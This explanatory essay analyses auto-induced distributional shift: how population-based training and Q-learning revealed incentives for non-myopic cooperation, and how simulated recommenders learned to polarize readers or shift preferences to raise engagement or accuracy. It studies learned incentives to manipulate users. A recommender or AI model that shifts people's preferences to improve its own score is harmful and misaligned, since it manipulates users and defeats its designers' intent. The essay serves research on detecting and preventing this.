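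PBT also produced cooperation with T = 1, where each ranking covers a single step, so the longer time-scale cannot be the reason. Krueger and colleagues explain this case by the correlation between an agent's current action and the reward it inherits. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so its inherited reward is probably 1. Its present cooperation didn't cause that reward, but the reward still raises its rank. The correlation survives even when PBT acts on every step, because PBT overwrites only a fifth of the learners each time and the rest still face the results of their own last move. A second control, Q-learning without an outer loop, isolates the correlation and is explained in the next section.

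When PBT's interval is two steps or more, both mechanisms operate and are hard to separate. PBT ranks agents by their reward on the last step, and cooperating on the step before raises that reward, so causation and correlation both favour cooperation.

### One defector among five cooperators

In an appendix, Krueger and colleagues illustrate the case of T = 1 with five agents and no inner loop. At first, all five always cooperate and earn 0. Then one agent, A1, switches to always defecting. PBT replaces 20 per cent of the agents at each step, which here means one agent.

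On the first step, A1 earns 1/2 and PBT copies it over one of the others, say A2. On the second step, A2 earns 1/2 because it defects in an environment where the last move was cooperation. A1 now earns −1/2, so PBT copies A2 over A1. Krueger and colleagues stop there, writing that "the cycle repeats".

However, it doesn't repeat if we continue under the same rules. The table is calculated from the payoffs, with D for defecting and C for cooperating. A3, A4 and A5 cooperate and earn 0 throughout.

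| Step | A1 | A2 | Replacement | Defectors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | A1 copied over A2 | 2 |
| 2 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | A2 copied over A1 | 2 |
| 3 | D, −1/2 | D, −1/2 | A3 copied over A1 | 1 |
| 4 | C, −1 | D, −1/2 | A3 copied over A1 | 1 |
| 5 | C, 0 | D, −1/2 | A3 copied over A2 | 0 |
| 6 | C, 0 | C, −1 | A3 copied over A2 | 0 |

Defection reaches two agents and then dies out. From the seventh step on, all five agents earn 0 again. A defector can beat the cooperators only on its first step in an environment with a cooperative past. On the third step, neither defector has such an environment any more, so both fall behind the cooperators. Ties don't affect the outcome, because tied agents are always interchangeable.

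The full trace supports the explanation better than a repeating cycle would, because in it selection removes defection altogether. One replacement, on the fourth step, changes nothing. The new cooperator in A1's place ranks last because its predecessor's defection lowers its reward, so PBT overwrites it with an identical agent while A2 continues to defect.

If one of five constant defectors instead switches to cooperation, it earns −1 on its first step while the others earn −1/2, so PBT with T = 1 immediately overwrites that agent. In this example, selection on every step can therefore preserve cooperation but cannot spread it from a single agent.

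PBT can favour cooperation when T = 2. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 and then 0, but PBT ranks agents only by the second reward, so the cooperator comes first. After four intervals, all five agents cooperate. A lone defector among cooperators earns 1/2 and then −1/2, so it comes last at its first ranking and disappears.

Real learners in the test are less clear-cut than those in the example, because they choose partly at random and the inner loop keeps pushing them towards defection. Still, the example fits the finding that large populations fail the test more often. Large populations contain near-constant cooperators at the start, and these may be necessary for failure when T = 1.

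### Selecting often or over a long horizon

A shorter interval between PBT's selection steps strengthens selection, partly because the inner loop has less time to undo its effects. But the ranking then leaves out benefits that take longer than the interval to appear.

The inner loop's average update determines how long it takes to reduce cooperation. An agent that cooperates on 90 per cent of steps falls to 50 per cent after about 27 updates with a learning rate of 1, about 270 with a rate of 0.1 and about 2,700 with a rate of 0.01. At the starting rates used in the experiments, an interval of 10 steps is too short for any learner to lose that much cooperation on average, while an interval of 100 steps is long enough for nearly three in ten learners.

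PBT may also slow the inner loop. It copies learning rates along with parameters, and a cooperator with a low learning rate stays a cooperator longer, so low rates should spread. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss whether this happened in their runs, though they cite earlier work by Sutton and others in which meta-learning improved performance by keeping the inner loop from converging.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) examines how often PBT should select among learners, and describes a similar process in ordinary RL. Lowering the learning rate often brings a quick gain, so PBT copies the learners with low rates, and the population then refines a mediocre solution and stops looking for better ones. Frequent copying also makes the learners more alike, so there is little variation left to select from. PBT can eventually do worse than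 random search, which trains learners with different settings and never selects among them during the run. Very long intervals between selections also cause problems, because poor learners survive for longer and PBT comes to resemble random search.

Doulazmi and colleagues thus find that frequent selection favours short-term gains, whereas in the dilemma it produced the most far-sighted behaviour. The two results are compatible because the benefits take very different lengths of time to arrive. In the dilemma, the benefit of cooperation arrives after one step, so a selection interval of two steps is long enough to capture it. Doulazmi and colleagues selected every million steps in their reference setting and judged the results over runs of about a billion steps. For auto-induced distributional shift, the effect of selection depends on how the interval compares with the delay before a changed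 input distribution improves the score. If readers take a month to leave a news site, a daily ranking of learners will mostly reflect the score lost while driving them away.

People who use PBT in its original form accept a long interval for other reasons. Jaderberg and colleagues call the method "inherently greedy" and let a learner train until gradient descent has had a significant effect before the outer loop acts on it. Carlsmith gives a more extreme example. In it, 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft, with ordinary updates along the way, and the designers keep the agent that does best in the final game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. But the designers select only once in 100 games, and Carlsmith thinks such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent.

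Doulazmi and colleagues propose a way to avoid the trade-off. They divide 32 agents into four groups that select at different intervals, ranging from one million to 50 million steps. The slowest group selects only about 20 times in a billion steps. If an agent in a slower group does better than a weak agent in a faster group, the faster group copies the better agent's parameters and hyperparameters. When a slower group copies from a faster one, it takes only the parameters.

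They designed this method to improve final performance and did not study shifts in the inputs. In principle, it could also reveal incentives whose benefits arrive late, because the slow groups would allow time for those benefits to appear and the fast groups could then spread the parameters responsible. A simple test would be a version of the dilemma in which cooperation brings a benefit after 50 steps instead of one.

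## Why did a learner that ignores the future still cooperate?

Some Q-learning runs ended in cooperation because the algorithm credits an action with all the reward that arrives on the same step, including the part caused by the agent's previous action. Krueger and colleagues gave this learner a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, so neither a longer horizon nor selection among learners can explain the cooperation.

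Q-learning keeps an estimate, known as a Q-value, of what each action is worth in each situation. The estimate usually combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of the next situation. With γ = 0 the second part drops out. The agent in the dilemma observes nothing, so it has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Krueger and colleagues computed each as a sample average:

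Q(*a*) = (total reward on steps where the agent took *a*) / (number of those steps)

The agent takes the action with the higher estimate 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. If the random choice picks each action equally often, the agent departs from its preferred action on 5 per cent of steps.

### Ten runs out of thirty

Krueger and colleagues found that the agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, where its estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. In the other 20 it learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. These runs lasted 3,000 steps. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended them to 50,000 steps, though they say they have no proof that it is permanent.

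According to an appendix, the agent starts with one synthetic memory, in which it defected after defecting and received a reward of −1/2. Its first real step also always follows cooperation, whereas in the standard test the previous action is chosen by coin toss. Without a start of this kind, the agent learned to defect every time.

Both conditions favour cooperation. The memory gives defection a poor average before the agent has tried it, and the cooperative start means that cooperating on the first step earns 0 instead of −1. A few early rewards can matter a lot because the averages initially rest on little data. Suppose cooperating has always earned 0, then the agent defects at random, cooperates again and receives −1. Its average for cooperating falls to −0.25 if it had cooperated 3 times before the defection, but only to −0.03 if it had cooperated 30 times. The timing of the first few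 random defections probably decided which runs ended in cooperation.

The finding is limited because it depends on a special start. It shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour even without an outer loop, but it provides little evidence of how often non-myopic behaviour would occur in practice. The paper's main text shows five runs, three of them cooperative, and leaves the starting conditions to the appendix, which makes the failure look more common than it was. Still, one synthetic memory has almost no weight in an average after thousands of steps, so although it can help start the cooperation, something in the learning process has to keep it going.

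### Defection leads under any fixed policy

Suppose the agent cooperates with the same probability *q* on every step. Its previous move was then also cooperation with probability *q*. Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, while defecting earns 1/2 and −1/2, so the two actions are worth

Q(cooperate) = *q* − 1

Q(defect) = *q* − 1/2

Defection is worth 1/2 more than cooperation whatever *q* is. The runs that ended in defection fit this well. An agent that prefers to defect and cooperates on 5 per cent of steps should estimate −0.95 for cooperation and −0.45 for defection, and the reported values were −0.92 and −0.45. The agent cooperates only about 150 times in such a run, so a few cooperative steps early on could account for the small difference.

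The cooperative runs don't fit any fixed policy. With *q* = 0.95, the estimates should be −0.05 for cooperating and 0.45 for defecting. The first is close to the reported −0.07, but the second is too high by about half a point. Since a defection earns 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection, an average of −0.07 for defecting means that only 43 per cent of the agent's defections followed cooperation. If the agent had preferred to cooperate and defected only by chance, the figure would have been about 95 per cent. The agent must therefore have had periods when it preferred to defect and did so several times in a row.

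Krueger and colleagues explain the result by a correlation between the agent's previous move and its current one, which holds "so long as the policy did not just change". But if the policy never changed, each move would be an independent draw and there would be no correlation. The correlation appears when the averages pool data from different periods. Each period contributes mostly repeats of the move it favours, either cooperation after cooperation or defection after defection. In the pooled data, cooperating can therefore look as good as defecting, although it is worse by 1/2 within every period.

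### One cycle of the two estimates

The table follows the estimates of an agent that has cooperated 860 times and defected 140 times. At the start, its estimate for cooperation is slightly higher. The table covers a random defection and the next few steps, assuming no further random moves.

| Previous move | Move now | Reward | Q(cooperate) | Q(defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the cycle) | | | −0.0700 | −0.0705 |
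| Cooperated | Defects at random | 1/2 | −0.0700 | −0.0665 |
| Defected | Defects | −1/2 | −0.0700 | −0.0695 |
| Defected | Defects | −1/2 | −0.0700 | −0.0725 |
| Defected | Cooperates | −1 | −0.0711 | −0.0725 |
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 0 | −0.0710 | −0.0725 |

The random defection earns a high reward because it follows cooperation, and this raises defection's average reward above cooperation's. The agent then chooses to defect, but these defections earn low rewards because they follow other defections. After two of them, cooperation has the higher average again. The agent's first return to cooperation earns −1, the lowest reward in the game, but this barely changes an average taken over 861 steps. The agent then earns 0 on each step until the next random defection, about 20 steps later on average.

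The estimate for defecting therefore falls quickly when defection stops being well rewarded, while the estimate for cooperating barely reflects the loss from switching back to cooperation. If the agent could observe its previous move, it would keep separate estimates for the two situations. The estimate for defecting would be higher by 1/2 in each, and with γ = 0 the cycle would disappear.

The cycle also explains how often the agent cooperates. Over a long run, the agent's average reward is −0.5 times the fraction of steps on which it defects, even if its policy changes. When both estimates are equal, each must equal this average. A shared value of −0.07 therefore means that the agent defects on 14 per cent of steps and cooperates on 86 per cent, which agrees with the 80 to 90 per cent that Krueger and colleagues report.

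It is even possible to predict the shared value from the exploration rate. Whichever action the agent prefers, the chance that it cooperates just after defecting is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, if we ignore the steps where its preference changes. These are the only cooperative steps that earn anything other than 0. If *c* is the share of all steps on which the agent cooperates, the average for cooperating is −0.0475/*c*. Setting this equal to the overall average, −(1 − *c*)/2, gives

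*c*(1 − *c*) = 0.095

In the mostly cooperative solution, *c* = 0.89 and the shared value is −0.05. The observed value was a little lower, probably because changes of preference add some extra switches from defection back to cooperation.

With 1 per cent exploration, the same calculation gives cooperation on 99 per cent of steps, so reducing exploration would increase cooperation in any run that reached this cycle. Above an exploration rate of about 29 per cent, the equation has no solution, because *c*(1 − *c*) can't exceed 1/4, and every run should end in defection regardless of how it started. Krueger and colleagues report results only for 10 per cent, but this prediction would be easy to test.

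### The same cycle in pricing algorithms

Economists have found much the same process while studying whether pricing algorithms can collude without being told to. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed two separate Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has two dollars and decides whether to put them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 before the players divide it equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money, but both earn more if both invest than if neither does.

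In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, the players often cooperated when *g* was large, with occasional shared lapses into defection. When one player discovers that defecting brings a higher reward, the other soon finds that cooperating now brings a lower one and defects as well. Defecting then brings both a low reward, while their estimates for cooperating still reflect the period when both cooperated, so both return to cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The players experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each player's reward depends on what both do.

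In the test by Krueger and colleagues, the agent's own previous move acts as the second player. With *g* = 4/3, the investment game has the same payoffs as that test after a change of units. Banchio and Mantegazza study learning in the limit of very many tiny updates, for players who start with the same estimates as each other. They prove that below a threshold level of exploration, which is 0.29 for *g* = 4/3, the players either defect or reach equal estimates for the two actions and cooperate most of the time, depending on their starting estimates. At 10 per cent exploration and γ = 0, the estimate shared by the two actions is −0.05 in the units of the dilemma test, the same as in the calculation above.

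(One sentence in their discussion reverses the direction of the threshold. Their proof has cooperation disappear when exploration is high, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) restates the result that way.)

This is good support for the mechanism, since the theory came from a different field and still gives roughly the right value. It also makes the need for a special start less suspicious, because a process with two stable outcomes depends on where it begins. The synthetic memory may just have started some runs in the region that leads to cooperation. Such starts can also come from ordinary practice. Banchio and Mantegazza began their simulations with both estimates above the highest value possible in the game, which is a common way to make a learner try every action. But the match is not exact, because their learners give recent rewards a constant weight, whereas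 the sample averages in the dilemma weight all rewards equally, and their proof concerns a continuous approximation. The share of starts that leads to cooperation in the original test is still unknown.

In one example, γ is 0, so two firms ignore future profits as they repeatedly choose between a low price and a high one. Each earns 1 if both charge the high price and 5/8 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. When each firm updates only its profit estimate for the price it charged, the firms can settle on the high price, depending on their starting estimates. When each also updates its estimate for the other price, using the profit it would have made, they always end up at the low price.

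This second kind of update would also eliminate cooperation in the dilemma. After every step, the learner would record what each action would have earned given the same previous move. Defecting would earn exactly 1/2 more each time, so it would soon rank above cooperating and stay there. Cooperation therefore depends on comparing rewards that the learner collected after different previous moves.

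Other work attributes cooperation between Q-learners to strategies that respond to past play. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which such learners adopt Pavlov, a strategy that repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Such strategies can't explain cooperation in the dilemma test, where the agent observes nothing.

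### An action as evidence

Krueger and colleagues informally describe this correlation as reasoning in which the agent takes its present cooperation as a sign of a higher reward. Evidential decision theory recommends this kind of reasoning. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises the theory as "Choose the action with the best news value." Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. If only the present reward matters, it recommends defecting here, because nothing the agent does now can change its previous move.

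Newcomb's problem is the standard case where the two theories disagree. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, but players who take only the opaque box tend to find the million.

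The dilemma test is a version of Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models the predictor's guess as a random draw from the player's own policy. If the guess was one box, taking one box earns a reward of 10 and taking both earns 15. If the guess was two boxes, the rewards are 0 and 5. Multiplying the dilemma's rewards by 10 and adding 10 gives exactly these numbers, with cooperation corresponding to taking one box. The agent's previous move corresponds to the prediction, and it is also a draw from the agent's policy as long as the policy has not changed since.

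Sample averages are also a natural estimate of news value. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that evidential decision theory needs only observational data, meaning records of what agents did and what they received afterwards. A Q-learner averages such records of its own behaviour. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) argues more generally that a learner that repeats what has worked well ends up following evidential decision theory.

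But the evidential reading doesn't predict what the learner does. An evidential reasoner would choose a policy of always cooperating over one of always defecting, because it earns more in the long run. The Q-learner defected in two thirds of the runs and in all runs without the special start. Even where it cooperated, its estimates for the two actions were roughly equal. An action is evidence about the previous move only for someone who is unsure which policy produced both. Once the policy is fixed and known, cooperating now gives no further evidence about the last step, so defecting is the better choice on evidential grounds too. The learner's averages contain evidence about the previous move only while they mix periods with different policies.

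### What value-based learners can settle on

Bell and colleagues study learners that choose actions by their estimated value. They prove that any policy such a learner settles on must be *ratifiable*, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and its exploration fades away. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the learner follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is not ratifiable, because someone known to take one box would gain by taking both. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which in the dilemma means always defecting.

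The cooperative runs do not contradict this theorem, because their exploration stayed at 10 per cent and their preferred action kept changing. Bell and colleagues also consider learners whose policies never settle but whose long-run action frequencies do. If exploration fades, any actions that keep a positive share must be equally good when the learner always takes them. Always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns −1/2, so a mixture of 86 per cent cooperation and 14 per cent defection could not last under those conditions.

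Their results don't rule out a more extreme outcome, in which the share of cooperation approaches 100 per cent while brief returns to defection continue forever. The calculation for lower exploration rates suggests this outcome, but the results don't show that it happens. A learner that stops exploring altogether can even settle on cooperation permanently, because it no longer collects evidence that defecting would bring more reward. Designers commonly turn exploration off gradually, but they can't count on that to restore myopic behaviour.

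Bell and colleagues contrast their learners with ones that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Earlier work, including Oesterheld's, usually finds that those learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential value. In Newcomb's problem, that policy earns the most. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the failure of ordinary action values to reach such policies as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Evaluating whole policies would be harmful for a designer who wants to prevent auto-induced distributional shift, because a policy's value includes the benefits of the inputs it has brought about. Population-based training already scores learners this way, which helps explain why it produced cooperation without the special start that Q-learning needed.

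## Does the effect appear in recommender systems?

Field studies and simulations both show that recommender systems change who uses them and what their users like. It is harder to show that training teaches a recommender to cause these changes because they raise its score. The clearest evidence that it does comes from simulations, where the researchers decided how easily users could change.

### A simulated news site

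Krueger and colleagues followed their unit tests with a toy news site that has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type *x* has a loyalty, *g*(*x*), which determines how often it visits. It also has an interest, *W*(*x*, *y*), in each article type *y*. Each step of the simulation runs as follows:

1. The site draws a reader type *x* with probability proportional to e^*g*(*x*).
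2. The recommender sees the type, predicts what the reader will click and puts an article of type ŷ in the top position.
3. The reader clicks on an article of type *y* with probability proportional to e^*W*(*x*, *y*).
4. The reader type's loyalty and interests change.

The changes in the last step follow two rules:

*g*(*x*) ← *g*(*x*) + α₁ · *W*(*x*, ŷ)

*W*(*x*, ŷ) ← *W*(*x*, ŷ) + α₂

Readers therefore visit more often if the top article interests them, and less often if their interest in it is negative. Seeing an article always raises their interest in that type of article. The simulation then rescales the reader type's interests so that their squares add up to 1, which means a gain for one article type reduces the others. Krueger and colleagues set α₁ to 0.03 and α₂ to 0.003.

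These small changes add up. Each visit raises a reader type's loyalty by at most 0.03, so the type needs at least 100 visits to gain 3 points. If the other nine types started with the same loyalty and have not changed, it then makes up 69 per cent of the audience, and 98 per cent once it has gained 6 points.

The current click depends only on the reader's existing interests, not on the top article. Any benefit from changing the readers comes in later steps. The recommender is a small neural network that learns by gradient descent to predict each click, so its inner loop gives it no credit for that benefit.

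Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each on its own copy of the site. All copies started with the same readers and then diverged. With population-based training (PBT), the outer loop ranked the recommenders by accuracy every 10 steps and overwrote the worst four with copies of the best four, without changing any hyperparameters. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials and used the same random seeds with and without PBT.

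PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically ended up as a single reader type after a few hundred steps.

### Faster learning or a learned incentive?

Readers also changed without PBT. Some change is unavoidable under these rules because interest in the top article rises whatever the recommender shows. A recommender that learns what its readers like also makes them more loyal, and it gets the most training on the types that visit most often. A site can therefore lose most of its reader types even if nothing in the training favours losing them.

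Because the seeds matched, the extra drift under PBT must come from the copying. This doesn't yet show that PBT selected for drift, because copying also produced accurate recommenders sooner, and accurate recommenders may cause more drift as a side effect.

Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the amount of drift at equal accuracy. They measured changes in interests by the angle between a reader type's original and current interests (the cosine distance), and changes in the audience by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If drift were only a side effect of accuracy, recommenders with the same accuracy should have caused the same drift. But PBT recommenders caused more drift above about 60 per cent accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can act on the incentive that PBT reveals.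 More drift at equal accuracy also suggests that more of a recommender's score comes from having readers who are easier to predict, and less from better predictions.

This comparison is better than looking at total drift, but it doesn't control for timing. PBT recommenders reach a given accuracy earlier, when their readers have had less time to change, and this alone could explain the lower drift below 60 per cent accuracy, without incentives. Timing could also contribute to the higher drift above 60 per cent, because the comparison averages over all steps, and a recommender that becomes accurate early spends more of the run at high accuracy while its readers keep changing. Comparing recommenders at the same accuracy and the same step would control for timing.

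Krueger and colleagues stress that they built drift into the environment, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality". Their findings also hold only if the reader types start out about equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests. They suspect that when interests change too quickly, recommenders must keep relearning their predictions, which leaves the outer loop little chance to favour drift. Context swapping worked in the unit tests but did not noticeably reduce the drift here.

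The published rules also seem to omit something needed to repeat the experiment. If the squares of a reader type's interests add up to 1, at most 24 per cent of that type's clicks can go to its favourite article, so no recommender could predict clicks with 60 per cent accuracy. The simulation may have multiplied the interests by some constant before turning them into probabilities, or "accuracy" may refer to something other than clicks.

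### Stable and optimal models

Research on performative prediction gives a more exact way to separate drift from the incentive to cause it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

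They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. The parameters θ appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Two kinds of model follow from this:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it induces. Its designers could retrain it on those data and get the same model back.
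- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, so that no other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself induce.

A model is stable if no other model would perform better on the data that results from deploying it, even though deploying a different model might change that data. Finding the optimal model requires evaluating each model on the data that would result from its own deployment.

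Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example also works for a news site. Suppose that, if predictions had no influence, one group of readers would click on political stories 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. A model predicts a rate of 1/2 + θ for the first group and 1/2 − θ for the second. The predictions affect what readers see, so the first group's actual click rate becomes 0.7 + 0.2θ and the second's becomes 0.3 − 0.2θ. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

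| Model | θ | Predicted rate, first group | Actual rate, first group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any influence | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining leads to the stable model. A model that predicts 70 per cent produces a rate of 74 per cent. The next model predicts 74 per cent and produces 74.8 per cent, and the prediction and the rate quickly converge on 75 per cent. In general, if the first group's natural rate is 1/2 + μ and a prediction moves it by εθ, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

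The optimal model predicts 83.3 per cent, although the real rate is 76.7 per cent, because the higher prediction makes readers more predictable. This reduces the loss by more than the inaccuracy increases it. If the designers retrained the model on the data it produced, the new model would predict 76.7 per cent, and further retraining would bring the prediction back to 75 per cent.

The stable model moves the first group from 70 to 75 per cent. This is auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), but it doesn't require an incentive to cause shift. The optimal model moves the group another 1.7 points, and only training that takes the model's influence into account would favour this extra shift. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present because the optimal model has the lower loss, and training reveals the incentive if it pushes the model past the stable point towards the optimal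 one.

The unit tests fit this description too. In the dilemma, always defecting is stable and always cooperating is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards enough to have one clear minimum) and the data respond only weakly to the model. If one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together, which limits how much a learner can gain from its influence on the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that in general stable models can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that minimize performative risk directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the optimal model's risk is never higher than a stable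 model's, but that neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

"Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest loss. A model that pushes readers into predictable habits can have the lowest loss, so an algorithm that finds the optimum may produce the behaviour that Krueger and colleagues want to avoid.

Krueger sees ADS as slightly more general than performative prediction because it also covers systems that don't make predictions. He thinks it matters more that his work is about the incentive to cause the shift, a question he thought performative prediction researchers were approaching only slowly. Work on ADS and performative prediction began independently, and *Performative Prediction* appeared in February 2020, between his workshop paper and the full ADS paper. He considers his work much closer to research on causal influence diagrams, which show how a system's decisions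 can affect its reward.

### When readers also change for other reasons

In the coin example, all change comes from the model. Lee and Zrnic extend the theory to data that also drift by themselves. At time *t* the distribution is

D_*t*(θ) = (1 − α_*t*) · D(θ) + α_*t* · P_*t*

where P_*t* is a distribution that the model cannot affect and α_*t* is its share of the data.

Suppose the model influences only half of the readers in the example. The stable prediction for the first group is then 72.2 per cent, and the optimal prediction is 75 per cent. If the natural click rate of the uninfluenced half falls from 70 to 60 per cent, perhaps because an election is over, the stable prediction falls to 66.7 per cent and the optimal prediction to 68.8 per cent. Both targets move even though the model's influence on its readers has not changed.

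Lee and Zrnic therefore judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the extra loss it accumulates compared with a moving sequence of stable or optimal models. For repeated retraining, they prove a bound on this regret that grows with the total distance the stable model moves. They ran simulations based on credit data from 30,000 people. Giving the outside part of the data a larger share made the stable model easier to track when that part stayed fixed, but harder to track when it jumped randomly.

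Lee and Zrnic analyse an algorithm for finding the optimal model. It deploys two slightly different models, for instance to two halves of the population, compares their losses after people have responded, and moves the parameters towards the better one. PBT does something similar when it copies recommenders whose audiences have become easier to predict. If a company tested two recommenders on separate groups of users for several months and kept the more successful one, it would also be selecting partly on how each had changed its users.

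### Recommenders that count future clicks

To separate a learned incentive from drift, we have to ask what the recommender would have learned if it could not influence its users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Drift alone does not meet this definition, because a recommender can change its users without learning anything from the change.

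Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated readers. In each episode it makes 30 recommendations to one reader, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes partisan readers more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They based this rule on research into political polarization on social media, but simplified it heavily.

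The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. It first showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles to find out which side the reader was on. It then showed left-wing readers mainly right-wing articles for about the second quarter of the episode, and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. After the first phase, it did the reverse for right-wing readers. The recommender used the same strategy on partisan readers who were not included in its training.

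This is good evidence of a learned incentive. Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing reader immediately reduces expected clicks by 0.3, and the recommender has already identified the reader's side by then. The benefit comes later, when the chance of a click on a left-wing article may have risen from 40 to as much as 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report training a recommender in a world without influence, as their definition would require, but the centrist readers serve as a partial control. These readers have no opposing side, so nothing can polarize them, and the recommender just showed them what they already liked.

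One comparison shows how similar drift can look when the recommender has no incentive to cause it. A simple baseline recommended at random for the first third of the episode, then kept to the source with the most clicks so far. It scored about as well as the trained recommender. About a third of its random recommendations to partisan readers would have come from the opposing side, so it must have polarized some of them by accident and then benefited from that.

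Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. All users start near 130°, but a recommender can get more engagement from users near 80° or 270° because they choose more predictably. Users tend to adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see.

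Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon and myopic recommenders with the same RL algorithm. The long-horizon one concentrated users' preferences in one region, and the myopic one did so much less. The table shows total engagement with the items users chose, measured first by their preferences at the time and then by two other standards.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Long-horizon |
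|---|---|---|
| The users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped create. The same items had an average value of zero under the users' original preferences.

Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate how preferences would change without a recommender. Users' preferences drifted under these too, though in a different direction. The difference between this baseline and the drift under the myopic recommender shows that a system can shift preferences just by serving current tastes. The further change under the long-horizon recommender is evidence of a learned incentive, because only that recommender was rewarded for future engagement. But Carroll and colleagues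 say that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on this incentive, and that some real settings may be different.

Both long-horizon systems were designed to maximize future engagement, and changing users was one way to do it, so neither simulation involves a hidden incentive that an outer loop reveals. Optimizing directly for long-term engagement may matter more in practice than PBT does, because commercial recommenders have started to use RL for this purpose. Carroll and colleagues mention work by YouTube and Meta. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

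### Evidence from real users and newer simulations

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) summarizes several studies showing that recommenders influence real people. Adomavicius and colleagues found in 2013 that recommendations pull people's ratings towards the system's predictions. In 2014, Hosanagar and colleagues reported from a field study that personalization made people's consumption more alike. In 2019, Lee and Hosanagar showed in a randomized field experiment that a recommender's design affects the diversity of sales.

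These findings show that drift occurs. The finding on ratings also suggests an incentive to cause it, since a system that pulls ratings towards its predictions can raise its measured accuracy without getting better at predicting. But the findings do not show that training taught a system to exploit this incentive. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* points out that this research treats the recommender as a single unit. The research therefore cannot show how much of the influence comes from the training algorithm rather than from other parts of the design.

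*SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate film viewers. In one experiment, a recommender showed 50 simulated viewers only action and horror films. The viewers rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. They tended to give higher ratings to the kinds of film they had seen most often, especially after more than 20 pages, and lower ratings to very different kinds. This can only be drift, because the recommender followed a fixed rule and learned nothing. It is also uncertain how closely the simulated viewers resemble real ones, and *SimUSER* calls for validation on other data.

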